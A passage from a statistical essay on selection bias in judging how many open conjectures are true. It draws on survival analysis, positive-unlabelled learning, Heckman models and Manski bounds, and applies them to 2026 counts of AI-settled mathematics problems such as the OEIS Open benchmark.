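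Advertisers have a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product weeks later, so a click without a purchase may still lead to one. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) models the delay together with whether a purchase will happen. In the notation above, a click followed by a purchase after d days contributes πf₁(d) to the likelihood, and one without a purchase after a days contributes πS₁(a) + 1 − π. This is the joint likelihood with S₀ equal to 1, because customers never report a decision not to buy. If 10% of clicks lead to purchases and the delay is exponential with an average of ten days, a click without a purchase has a 6% chance of still producing one after five days, and about 0.5% after 30 days.

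Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, write that Chapelle's model assumes a fixed window, 30 days in their data, after which a click that has not led to a purchase never will. Conjectures have no such window. Mathematicians cannot infer from the age of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, how it would be settled.

Real delays between clicks and purchases are often not exponential. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) estimates their shape from the data, and its model predicted purchases better than the exponential one. This works for advertising because nearly all delays are shorter than the period covered by the data. For conjectures, a more flexible curve would fit the first 50 years better but would not show what happens after that. The same limit applies to the importance weights that *A Feedback Shift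 Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) uses in place of Chapelle's likelihood.

### Labels of only one kind

The checking programs in FrontierMath: Open Problems can give only one label, "has a solution". *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) surveys methods for such data. An unlabelled case may be positive or negative, and no method can distinguish the two without assumptions about how cases get labels or how the two classes differ.

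Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that every positive case has the same probability c of having a label. They train an ordinary classifier to estimate g(X), the probability that a case has a label, and then divide by c:

P(positive | X) = g(X)/c.

In the earlier example, 75% of the problems have solutions and solvers have found half of those, so 37.5% of the problems have labels. Dividing 0.375 by c = 0.5 gives 75% again. The probability that an unlabelled problem has a solution is (1 − c)/c × g(X)/(1 − g(X)). This gives 60%, which matches the earlier figure for the share of open problems that have solutions.

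In practice c is unknown. Elkan and Noto estimate it as the average of g(X) over the labelled cases, which works only if those cases can be recognised as positive from their features. They simulated 500 positive points that were easy to tell apart from 1,000 negative ones, labelled 20% of the positives, and estimated c at 0.193. If the features carry no information about which problems have solutions, g(X) is 0.375 for every problem, and so is the estimate of c. The estimated share of problems with solutions is then 0.375/0.375, or 100%.

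A constant c is also unrealistic for mathematics, since people solve the easier problems first. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that labelled cases are often the easiest to obtain, and replaces c with a probability that varies between cases. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) lets this probability depend on some of the features and fits the model with an EM algorithm. For FrontierMath, the features would have to capture both how hard each problem is and whether it has a solution.

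### Combining two models

Inverse probability weighting needs a good model of which conjectures get settled. An alternative is to model the truth values directly, using m(X), the estimated share of true conjectures with features X, and to average m(X) over all conjectures. A doubly robust estimator combines the two. It averages

m(X) + R × (Y − m(X))/e(X)

over all conjectures, settled and open. The second term is zero for open conjectures, and for settled ones it corrects the errors of m.

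In the population of 600 tractable and 400 intractable conjectures, suppose m is wrongly set to 0.53 for every conjecture, but e is right. The correction adds 13 percentage points, which gives the correct estimate of 66%. Now suppose m is right (0.5 for tractable conjectures and 0.9 for intractable ones), but e is wrongly set to 0.52 for every conjecture. The average of m is already 66%, and the errors cancel within each group, so the correction adds nothing. If both are wrong, the estimate is 53%, the same as with no correction. *Semiparametric estimation of structural failure time model in continuous-time processes* (2018) describes the same property for a method that requires only one of its two models to be right.

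For censored data, *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* suggests a doubly robust correction when the censoring weights are unstable. This correction would not help with a kind of conjecture that has no settled examples, unless the outcome model m happened to be right for that kind. It also cannot correct for difficulty that the recorded features don't capture.

### Whether weights change a large neural network

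Weights that change an average may not change a predictor. If labels are missing at random, P(true | X) is the same for settled and open conjectures, so in the example, a model that can give different probabilities to tractable and intractable conjectures learns 0.5 and 0.9 with or without weights. A model that has to give every conjecture the same probability learns 0.53 without weights and 0.80 with the weights for open cases.

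Hidetoshi Shimodaira gave a general account of this in 2000. Weighting helps when a model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relationship, because the weights determine where it makes its errors. For example, weights can make a straight line fit a curve well in the region that matters. A large neural network can represent almost any relationship, so it is unclear whether weights affect it at all.

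Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs. The same was true when 5% of the training images were given the wrong label. A network that can fit every training label doesn't have to trade one error against another, so the weights make little difference.

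A penalty on large parameters partly preserved the effect of weighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect even where weighting had none. For a truth predictor, this suggests drawing a training sample in which intractable conjectures have their proper share, instead of giving them large weights. In the example, if the 40 intractable conjectures were to make up three quarters of the sample, the builder could keep only 13 tractable ones and would have to discard 467 labels.

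The fading is slow, however. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the training examples had extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to stabilise, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A truth predictor built by briefly fine-tuning a language model would therefore probably still reflect its example weights. How strongly it reflected them would depend on when training stopped, and Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

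Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and found the same pattern. Most of this evidence comes from weighting by class, which here would mean giving true and false conjectures different weights. Corrections for selection weight by features instead, so the results may not carry over exactly.

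*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a network to compress each case into a short list of numbers, then estimates the weights from those numbers. This method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants tested across six synthetic and real data sets. It could help with conjectures because different texts can have similar compressed forms, so settled and open conjectures may overlap in compressed form even where their full texts do not. The theory requires the compressed form to keep everything relevant to the label, but a network trained on settled conjectures could easily discard a property that matters only for open ones.

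Weights can also reveal miscalibration after training. The predictor that gives every conjecture a probability of 0.53 looks calibrated on held-out settled cases. But if its builder weights the tractable cases by 0.25 and the intractable ones by 9, about 80% of the weighted cases are true, so 0.53 is too low. This check works even if the weights had no effect on the network during training, provided the data set records tractability.

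### Which features people could record

Nobody records tractability, so in practice e(X) has to rely on substitutes. A conjecture's text usually shows its field and logical form. For *OEIS Open*, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI used a language model to search the revision history of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and identified the proposer of 488 of the 492 conjectures and the date of 489.

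These features describe a conjecture's origin and give little indication of how hard anyone has worked on it. Citations are a better indication, but Adamczewski could count only citations of the sequence a conjecture is about, and a paper can use a sequence without mentioning any conjecture about it. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's page on the sequence lists no links or references, so the count cannot distinguish a neglected conjecture from one its proposer spent years on.

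Settling a conjecture can also produce citations. Adamczewski had to exclude references to a recent set of AI proofs, which had already begun to appear on the encyclopedia's pages. If he had left them in, a model could have learned that conjectures with citations get settled, when some had citations only because they were settled. Any feature used to estimate e(X) should therefore describe the conjecture as it was before anyone settled it.

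Overlap quickly becomes a problem when the features include the proposer's identity. The 492 conjectures have 127 proposers, and Sun alone proposed 37% of them. Dividing the conjectures by proposer and five age groups would create 635 combinations, more than the number of conjectures. Most would contain one conjecture or none, and an estimate of e(X) from a single conjecture can only be 0 or 1. An analyst would have to group similar proposers, and it is not obvious which ones are similar.

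The best available measure of effort is a log of attempts that includes failures. In *OEIS Open*, three language models each attempted all 492 conjectures with a budget of $50 per conjecture, and settled 30%, 26% and 22%. A more elaborate system, AlphaProof Nexus, had settled 9% of them at a similar cost per solution. On a random subset of 100, with a budget of $200, the success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. The log would therefore need to record who or what made each attempt and how much it cost.

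Such a log removes one source of selection, since every conjecture on the list gets the same attention. It doesn't account for how the list was chosen. An AI model picked the conjectures from a larger set, with instructions to avoid famous problems and to prefer good candidates for automated proof, so the results are of little use for studying famous problems. The log also leaves out whatever mathematicians tried before 2026. Even with equal effort, some conjectures are more likely to be settled than others. Those still open after a $200 attempt are probably harder than the ones the models settled, and the spending record does not show whether harder conjectures are more often true.

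## Corrections when difficulty is not recorded

Weighting by recorded features fails if some unrecorded property, such as difficulty, affects both a conjecture's chance of being settled and its chance of being true. Several corrections exist, but each replaces the missing information with an assumption that the settled conjectures alone cannot confirm.

### Two histories with the same record

In the traditional model of competing risks, a laboratory animal has a potential time of death for each cause, and researchers observe only the earliest time and its cause. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that independent potential times could have produced any such record, even if the real ones are closely linked. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about how long the animals would live if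 one cause disappeared.

In his example with two linked causes of death, 37% of the animals would reach age 10 if only the first cause existed. An analyst who assumed the causes were independent would calculate 14% if the link is weak and 0.2% if it is strong. Without the assumption of independence, this survival rate is not identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

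Only part of this carries over to conjectures, because no conjecture has both a proof time and a refutation time. Tsiatis's problem also remains after every animal has died. The ambiguity about conjectures comes entirely from those still open, so if mathematicians eventually settled them all, anyone could count the true ones.

It can still be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 conjectures, any overall share of true conjectures π from 28% to 77% was compatible with the first 50 years of data. Let F₁(t) be the share of all conjectures proved by age t and F₀(t) the share refuted. For each such π, the survival functions

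S₁(t) = 1 − F₁(t)/π and S₀(t) = 1 − F₀(t)/(1 − π)

reproduce the record exactly. The table compares two of these possibilities.

| | 70% are true | 40% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Proof hazard, from age 0 to 50 | constant at 0.01 | rises from 0.018 to 0.034 |
| Refutation hazard, from age 0 to 50 | constant at 0.03 | falls from 0.015 to 0.005 |
| Proved by age 50 | 275 | 275 |
| Refuted by age 50 | 233 | 233 |
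| True among the 492 open | 86% | 25% |

The two histories have the same number of proofs and refutations in each of the 50 years, but if mathematicians eventually settle every conjecture, about 425 proofs are still to come in the first and about 125 in the second. An analyst who fits a mixture model with constant hazards will get the first history, because both hazards are constant only if π is 70%. The model's estimate for the open conjectures is a forecast of future proofs, and it comes from the shape the analyst assumed for the tail of the survival curve.

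Recorded features can sometimes help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds, for models in which features multiply the hazard or stretch the timescale. An analyst would have to assume, for example, that being in graph theory multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age. That assumption may be easier to defend than one about the next century of proofs.

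### Heckman's selection model

Economists have a similar problem with wages. A survey records a woman's wage only if she has a job, and women who could earn little are less likely to take one. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias as the effect of an omitted variable that analysts can estimate. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, describe the steps. The analyst first models who works, then calculates the average unrecorded advantage among working women with given features, and adds this average to the wage equation as a variable.

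Van de Ven and van Praag (1981), in *The demand for deductibles in private health insurance*, adapted the model to yes-or-no outcomes. For conjectures it has two equations:

Y = 1 if a(X) + u > 0, and Y = 0 otherwise

R = 1 if b(X, Z) + v > 0, and R = 0 otherwise.

The first determines whether a conjecture is true and the second whether it has been settled. The functions a and b depend on the recorded features X, and b may also depend on a further variable Z. The errors u and v stand for everything the features leave out. Each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is positive, conjectures that are easier to settle than their features suggest are also more likely to be true. If ρ is zero, labels are missing at random.

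Suppose the features carry no information, half of all conjectures are true, half have been settled, and ρ is 0.5. A conjecture is then true and settled if u and v are both positive, which has probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/360° = 1/4 + 30°/360° = 1/3.

Out of 1,000 conjectures, 500 are true and 500 have been settled. Of the settled conjectures, 333 are true, or about 2/3. The other 167 true conjectures are still open, so about 1/3 of the open conjectures are true.

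An analyst who knew that ρ was 0.5 could use the 500 settled cases to calculate correctly what share of the open ones are true. But the model has three unknowns, and the record contains only two numbers, the share of cases settled and the share of those that are true. Other values of ρ therefore fit the record equally well.

| ρ | True among settled | True among all | True among open |
|---|---|---|---|
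| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 78% | 90% |

Informative features can be used to estimate ρ, because the model predicts how the share of true conjectures among the settled ones should change as the chance of being settled rises. A variable Z that affects only b is best for this. Stata's *heckprobit*, the manual page for a program that fits this model, warns that without such a variable the model is "identified only by functional form", meaning that the estimate of ρ depends on the exact shape of the bell curve.

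Even with such a variable, the estimate can be nearly useless in a small sample. The manual's example predicts whether 95 families send their children to private school, as if the answer were known only for the 59 that voted for a higher property tax. The estimate of ρ is −0.70, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.999 to 0.962.

There is no reason to think that the unrecorded properties of conjectures follow a normal distribution. The earlier population of tractable and intractable conjectures, for instance, has two distinct groups. Winship and Mare review studies of a simpler version of Heckman's model, used to estimate an average when some values are cut off. When the errors are not normal, the bias is small for samples that are 75% complete, but substantial in almost all cases for samples that are less than half complete. The estimate can even be worse than the plain average of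 the observed cases. Only 47% of the problems in the Erdős database have been resolved, so a conjecture data set can easily be less than half complete.

### Variables that affect only the chance of being settled

Economists call a variable like Z an instrument. It must affect the chance that a conjecture gets settled and be otherwise unrelated to whether the conjecture is true. If two groups contain the same share of true conjectures but mathematicians have settled more of one group, comparing their labels gives some information about the conjectures that are harder to settle.

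McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, used this method to estimate what share of women in a rural part of South Africa had HIV. In 2010, 45% agreed to a test, and 27% of those tested positive. Late in the survey, interviewers began offering a food voucher. An earlier evaluation had found that the voucher raised participation by 25 percentage points. HIV was more common among the people tested after receiving a voucher, which suggests that people who would normally refuse a test were more likely to be infected. With the voucher as the instrument, the normal model put the rate among all women at 33%. A model with a different joint distribution of the errors fitted better and put it at 39%. Filling in the missing results from recorded features alone gave 28%.

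Prizes are an obvious candidate for an instrument because they attract attention to conjectures, and they would be a good one if a sponsor drew the conjectures by lot. But sponsors choose which conjectures get prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute picked important problems that had long resisted solution, so if difficulty is related to truth, having a prize is too. A prize that pays only for a proof would also give people little reason to look for a counterexample.

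Fame is a worse instrument. Mathematicians work more on famous conjectures, but many of these became famous because they survived years of testing or because other results support them, and both are evidence that they are true. Others became famous when someone settled them, so the outcome affects the instrument.

A new technique that reaches one field before another is more promising. For example, a language model can attempt a conjecture in Lean only if someone has defined the relevant objects there, which *OEIS Open* mentions as a limit on the areas of mathematics such tests can cover. Fields whose definitions were ready early got automated attempts first, for reasons that may have little to do with whether their conjectures are true. But fields can already differ in their share of true conjectures, so an analyst would need to compare each field before and after the technique arrived.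 The analyst would also need to exclude conjectures posed after that, because mathematicians may conjecture different things once they have a new tool. Another problem is that people develop techniques for problems they already expect to solve.

The technique could also be much better at finding counterexamples than proofs. The model would then be wrong even if the technique were unrelated to which conjectures are true, because the model requires ρ to stay the same when the instrument changes.

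### Random search budgets

Randomly assigned search budgets are the cleanest instrument because they can be related to a conjecture's truth only by chance. *OEIS Open* comes close to this design, since it gave a larger budget to a random subset of its conjectures.

Suppose that 20,000 open conjectures are split at random into two equal groups, and that a language model attempts each one.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
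|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Settled | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| True among settled | 2,216 (74%) | 2,804 (70%) |

If labels were missing at random, the two percentages would differ only by chance, typically by about one point here. The drop from 74% to 70% is therefore good evidence of selection bias. With 1,000 conjectures per group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of more than three points, so the same drop would be weak evidence.

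If the large budget settles everything the small one would have, it adds 1,000 labels, of which 588 (59%) are "true". These extra cases are the best available guide to the conjectures still open. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) applies a similar idea to surveys, extrapolating from early respondents to late ones and then to people who never answer.

A single estimate of the overall share of true conjectures requires an assumption about the 6,000 that the large budget left open. If 59% of them are true, as among the extra cases, the overall share is 63%. The normal model instead assumes that the share keeps falling as conjectures get harder. Its estimate of ρ is 0.5, which puts the share at 37% among the open conjectures and 50% overall. Both answers fit the table. Without any assumption about the 6,000, the overall share could be anywhere from 28% to 88%.

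Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it gives no information about conjectures that cannot be settled with either budget. Larger budgets would reduce their number, though probably not to zero, and an independent statement cannot be settled with any budget. A larger budget may also help refutations more than proofs, since a search for counterexamples can always be extended. In that case the comparison would still be fair, but the normal model would be unreliable.

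### Manski's bounds

In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1988) calculates bounds without modelling the missing cases. The overall rate of a yes-or-no outcome is lowest if every missing answer is "no" and highest if every one is "yes". His example uses a study of 106 homeless men in Minneapolis. Six months after the first interviews, the researchers found 64 of them, of whom 21 had a home. The rate for all 106 men was therefore between 20% (21/106), if none of the other 42 had a home, and 59% (63/106), if all of them did.

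In the earlier example with unrecorded tractability, mathematicians have settled 520 of 1,000 conjectures, and 276 of those are true. The overall share of true conjectures is therefore between 27.6%, if all 480 open conjectures are false, and 75.6%, if they are all true. This range is 48 percentage points wide because 48% of the conjectures are still open, so better data on the settled ones would not narrow it.

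Manski wanted the rate for a whole population, and the bounds are informative about that. Predicting the truth of open conjectures requires the rate among those conjectures, which the bounds don't restrict, so anywhere from none to all of the 480 could be true.

Heckman's model gives the same range as Manski's bounds if ρ is free. In the symmetric example, mathematicians have settled 500 of 1,000 conjectures and 333 of the 500 are true, so Manski's bounds on the overall share of true conjectures are 33% and 83%. The model's estimate of that share rises from 33% to 83% as ρ goes from 1 to −1. The model narrows the range only if something else determines ρ.

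Weaker assumptions can narrow the bounds without reducing them to a single number. Variables like fame, which fail as instruments, can still be used this way. Suppose mathematicians have proved 20% of famous conjectures and refuted 40%, and have proved 25% of obscure ones and refuted 5%. The share that are true is then between 20% and 60% for famous conjectures, and between 25% and 95% for obscure ones. If famous conjectures are at least as likely to be true as obscure ones, both shares must be between 25% and 60%. Economists call fame a monotone instrument under this assumption. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* warns that such bounds tend to be too narrow when estimated from a finite sample.

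### Limiting the difference between settled and open cases

A sensitivity analysis measures how different the open conjectures would have to be from the settled ones to change a conclusion. In the example, 276 settled conjectures are true and 244 are false, so the odds of truth among settled conjectures are about 1.13. If the odds among open conjectures are within a factor of 2 of this, they are between 0.57 and 2.26, and between 36% and 69% of open conjectures are true.

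| Largest factor allowed | True among open | True among all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 43% to 63% | 48% to 58% |
| 2 | 36% to 69% | 45% to 61% |
| 5 | 18% to 85% | 36% to 68% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 28% to 76% |

The real share among the open conjectures in that example is 80%, or odds of 4, which requires a factor of about 3.5. An analyst who considered a factor of 2 a generous upper limit would have reported a range that missed the real share by 11 points.

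By the odds identity, the odds of having been settled differ by the same factor between false and true conjectures. Of the 660 true conjectures, 276 are settled and 384 are open, so the odds that a true conjecture has been settled are 0.72. For false conjectures, the odds are 244 to 96, or 2.54, which is about 3.5 times as high. Guessing the share of open conjectures that are true may be harder for a mathematician than judging whether refutations in a given field could have been that much easier than proofs.

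An analyst can also leave out a recorded feature, such as field, calculate how far the odds of truth among settled conjectures then differ from the odds predicted for open ones, and ask whether an unrecorded property could plausibly matter as much. This is only a rough benchmark, because people tend to record features that are easy to observe, and tractability is not easy to observe.

Sometimes only the direction of the selection bias is clear. If mathematicians have settled false conjectures at least as readily as true ones, the share of true conjectures among the open cases is at least 53%, but could be as high as 100%. This assumption might be reasonable for statements of Goldbach's form that computers have extensively searched for counterexamples, provided proofs are rare. It would be much harder to defend for the twin prime conjecture, which no finite search could refute.

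### Point estimates or bounds

Economists disagree about whether to make strong assumptions and report a single estimate or to make weak ones and report a range. Manski argued that the normal model had not solved the selection problem, because it only "trades one set of assumptions for another". He recommended that researchers routinely report his bounds. He also described a rebuttal by James Heckman and Joseph Hotz, who held that models like Heckman's are useful if researchers specify them carefully.

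The best argument for a single estimate is that bounds often leave out what people know. In the HIV study, the bounds ran from 12% to 68%, too wide to guide health policy. But the researchers knew why people might refuse a test and how the vouchers had been handed out, and for women, their models gave broadly similar results with two different instruments and two error distributions. A truth predictor also has to return one probability for each conjecture. A range of 0% to 100% doesn't help someone decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

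The best argument for bounds is that a single estimate can look far more certain than it is. In the symmetric example, the same data imply that 33% of open conjectures are true if the correlation is assumed to be 0.5, and 90% if it is assumed to be −0.5. Adding a million more conjectures would make each estimate's margin of error tiny but would not bring the two estimates closer together.

Winship and Mare describe studies of job-training programmes that tested statistical corrections against randomised experiments. Heckman's methods gave estimates closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression did, but these estimates often still differed substantially from the experimental results and changed with the variables included. The samples were small, so this is weak evidence either way.

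Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, ran a survey with randomised incentives in Norway and linked it to administrative records for the whole population, so they could check corrections against the truth. Participants differed greatly from non-participants, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics. Existing corrections gave results that were either wide or far from the truth. A new model that allowed for two kinds of unrecorded differences in willingness to take part gave narrower results, closer to the truth. Good instruments and more flexible models can therefore help, but success in one survey is little evidence of how well they would work for conjectures.

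*Selection Without Exclusion* (Honoré and Hu, 2020) offers an intermediate method, which keeps most of Heckman's model but does not require an instrument or normally distributed errors. In a simulated example where the true effect is 1, it bounds the effect between 0.63 and 1.00, while an older method with fewer assumptions gives 0.39 to 1.24. Honoré and Hu's method uses the whole distribution of an outcome such as wages, whereas a truth label has only two values. McGovern and colleagues note that with a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst cannot recover the overall rate, even with an instrument, without assuming a distribution for the errors.

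The case for bounds is stronger for conjectures than for wages because truth labels contain less information, almost no good instruments exist yet, and often more than half of the conjectures are still open. A predictor can still return a single probability, but its builder should state which assumption produced it and how much it would change under others, for instance if the odds of truth differed by a factor of 2 or 5.

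A single estimate is useful because later results can contradict it, whereas no result can contradict a range of 0% to 100%. If a model estimates that 33% of open conjectures are true, and most of those settled over the next few years turn out to be true, something is probably wrong with the model. But the test is not entirely fair, because the next conjectures to be settled are likely to be the easier ones.

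## Whether long-open conjectures proved true as often as those settled earlier

At the start of 2026, thousands of conjectures were censored cases, meaning they were still open and had no truth label. By December, mathematicians and AI systems had settled hundreds of them. The new labels give some idea of whether a truth predictor trained on conjectures settled earlier would have been right about these.

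However, the newly settled conjectures are not a random sample of those that were open. If AI systems settle true and false conjectures at different rates, the share of "true" labels can change even if the proportion of open conjectures that are true does not. A count of proofs and refutations is not enough to tell whether that proportion changed.

### Famous problems and counterexamples

In the summer of 2026, it looked as if AI might be settling mostly false conjectures. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that language models had used counterexamples to solve almost all of their most famous problems. His examples were the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, and two results that OpenAI had just announced: the first known non-sofic group (roughly, a group that finite permutations cannot approximate) and a proof that certain Ramsey numbers grow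 faster than exponentially.

Gowers suggested that models do best on problems where trying many fairly standard ideas eventually works, because they can draw on a lot of mathematics and keep trying after many failures. He was less sure that this favours counterexamples, since there are many ways to look for one.

A backlog of false conjectures would produce the same pattern even if an AI system were not especially good at finding counterexamples. In the earlier example where mathematicians tried to prove 90% of conjectures, 95% of the settled ones were true but only 64% of the open ones were. An AI system that then settled the open true and false conjectures at equal rates would refute 36% of those it settled, while the mathematicians refuted 5% of theirs.

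Later counts do not support either idea. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If there had been a large backlog of false conjectures, the AI share should have been well above the human share.

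This is the closest like-for-like comparison available, because both shares come from the same list. The gap between a fifth and a quarter is too small to mean much, because if there were 60 AI results, for example, chance would typically move their share by five percentage points. The list may also be unusual, since papers often mention a conjecture because other results depend on it, and mathematicians probably rely more on conjectures they have good reason to believe.

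Gowers wrote in early August about a handful of famous cases, and he expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. Several of the most famous results since then have been proofs. Zvi reports that OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

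The share of counterexamples is also not quite the share of false conjectures, because it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Gowers gives the example of Ivan Vinogradov, who proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the statement that no starting point exists beyond which every odd number is such a sum, but nobody calls it a counterexample. Gowers would rather call the non-sofic group an example too, because he doubts that many experts strongly believed that all groups are sofic.

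A conjecture's truth label depends on its wording. The same discovery means that "every group is sofic" is now labelled false and "some group is not sofic" is labelled true. The share of true statements in a data set therefore partly reflects how people phrased their questions. If they usually state conjectures in the form they believe to be true, that share measures their judgement, but for questions without a favoured answer it reflects little more than their habits of wording.

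### Papers and press releases

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) made a much larger count in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*. They collected all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted on one server between March 1 and August 20, 2026, and used a language model to find those whose authors disclosed using AI. AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution in 1,712 papers, which contained 717 records of named open problems.

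| Status according to the papers | Records |
|---|---|
| Resolved as true | 329 |
| Resolved as false | 181 |
| Partially resolved | 93 |
| Open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

Of the 510 fully resolved records, 65% are "true", somewhat less than the 71% in the Erdős database. But the records come from papers, and people seldom write papers about failed attempts. The 103 open records are problems that the papers discuss, so they don't show how many attempts failed. The language model also took each status from the authors' description without checking the mathematics.

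By the odds identity, the same 510 records could come from different populations. If the authors and their AI systems were equally likely to settle true and false conjectures, 65% of the conjectures they attempted were true. That share falls to 48% if true conjectures were twice as likely to be settled as false ones, and rises to 78% if false ones were twice as likely to be settled.

Many of these conjectures had not been open for long. Jin and colleagues have a date for 329 of the 717 records (coincidentally also the number resolved as true), and only 92 of those 329 problems date from before 2000. The count is therefore better evidence about recent conjectures than about those that had been open for decades.

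The 372 results in OpenAI's October release came from a known pool of about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of the results, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27%, or about 100, as solutions of special cases. It counts 78 counterexamples, 21% of the 372. The rest are general arguments, some of which may also disprove a conjecture, so more than 78 conjectures could be false.

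Counting partial results as proofs makes the share of true conjectures look too high. If a conjecture covers all cases, proving a special case leaves it open, but refuting a special case refutes the whole conjecture. If all 78 counterexamples settled their problems completely, they make up a third of the 234 full solutions, compared with a fifth of full and partial results together.

The release contains results that clearly give no truth label. One is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a strip without placing them all on a line. It was a major advance, but R for the hypothesis stayed at 0 until November. Another lowers the upper bound on the exponent for matrix multiplication, which measures how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Whether the exponent is 2 remains open.

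If all 4,000 problems are yes-or-no questions, all 372 results are full solutions, and only the 78 counterexamples count as false, then the share of true conjectures is between 7% (294 of 4,000) and 98% (3,922 of 4,000). These are Manski's bounds, and they are 91 percentage points apart because 3,628 problems have no label. If only the 234 results reported as full solutions count, the gap is 94 points. Correcting a few mislabelled proofs would shift the bounds slightly but not narrow them much.

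Seeing OpenAI's unpublished failures would not narrow these bounds either, but it would let readers learn what kinds of problem the model settles. Leech and colleagues note that the success rate of about 9% is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The October list was probably harder, but nobody outside the company can check this without seeing the list.

### A fixed list with every failure recorded

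*OEIS Open* starts from a fixed list of open conjectures, so the denominator is known. George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the language model Gemini choose 500 of the 2,649 open conjectures in their corpus, and a Gemini-based program translated them into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492. According to *OEIS Open*, most have probably received little attention.

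A survival analysis of these attempts can use spending in place of time. Each conjecture's resolution cost is the amount spent when the model settles it, and the budget is the censoring point. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures within $50 each, so the other 345 have resolution costs of more than $50. Since every conjecture had the same budget, the censoring point doesn't depend on difficulty, and the survival function at $50 is 345/492, or 70%.

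With a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of the random subset of 100, leaving 56% open. Because the subset is random, the same model and budget should settle about 216 of the full 492. The earlier finding of ten extra percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending means that the hazard per dollar falls steeply. Ten more points cost $45 when spending rises from $5 to $50, but $450 when it rises from $50 to $500. If the trend continued from 44% at $200, settling everything would take about $80 million per conjecture, though the trend can't be expected to hold that far. The models also had information about their budgets, which may have affected how they spent them.

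Resolution costs can also show whether refutations come earlier than proofs. The paper's appendix covers the 153 conjectures that Opus 4.8 settled on the full list or Fable 5 settled on the random subset, and gives a verdict and a cost for the 100 most expensive.

| Cost of settling | Conjectures | Disproved |
|---|---|---|
| $3 or less, not listed | 53 | probably most |
| $3 to $9 | 36 | 7 (19%) |
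| $10 to $19 | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| $20 to $50 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| More than $50 | 6 | 1 (17%) |

The first row is an inference. Each model disproved roughly half of the conjectures it settled in the random subset. If that also holds for the 153, about 76 were disproved. Only 24 of the 100 listed were disproved, so about 52 of the 53 cheapest would have to be disproofs. The random subset is small, but even if the overall share were 42%, 40 of the 53 would have to be disproofs.

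The share of disproofs therefore starts high, drops below 20% as cost increases, and may rise again above $20. The rise could easily be chance. Of the 34 conjectures that cost at least $20, 35% were disproved, against 18% of the other 66, and a gap that large would appear by luck somewhat less than one time in ten. The initial drop is much larger. Someone who trained a truth predictor on the labels available after the first few dollars would have concluded that most of these conjectures were false, but 76 of the next 100 labels were "true".

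Small counterexamples explain some of the cheap disproofs, because a program can find them almost at once. Errors in translating conjectures into Lean explain others. In a discussion with OEIS contributors, Adamczewski (2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*) recommended scepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5. One contributor had found a disproof of the claim that a sequence is defined for every positive n, but the disproof used n = 0, which the Lean version had mistakenly included.

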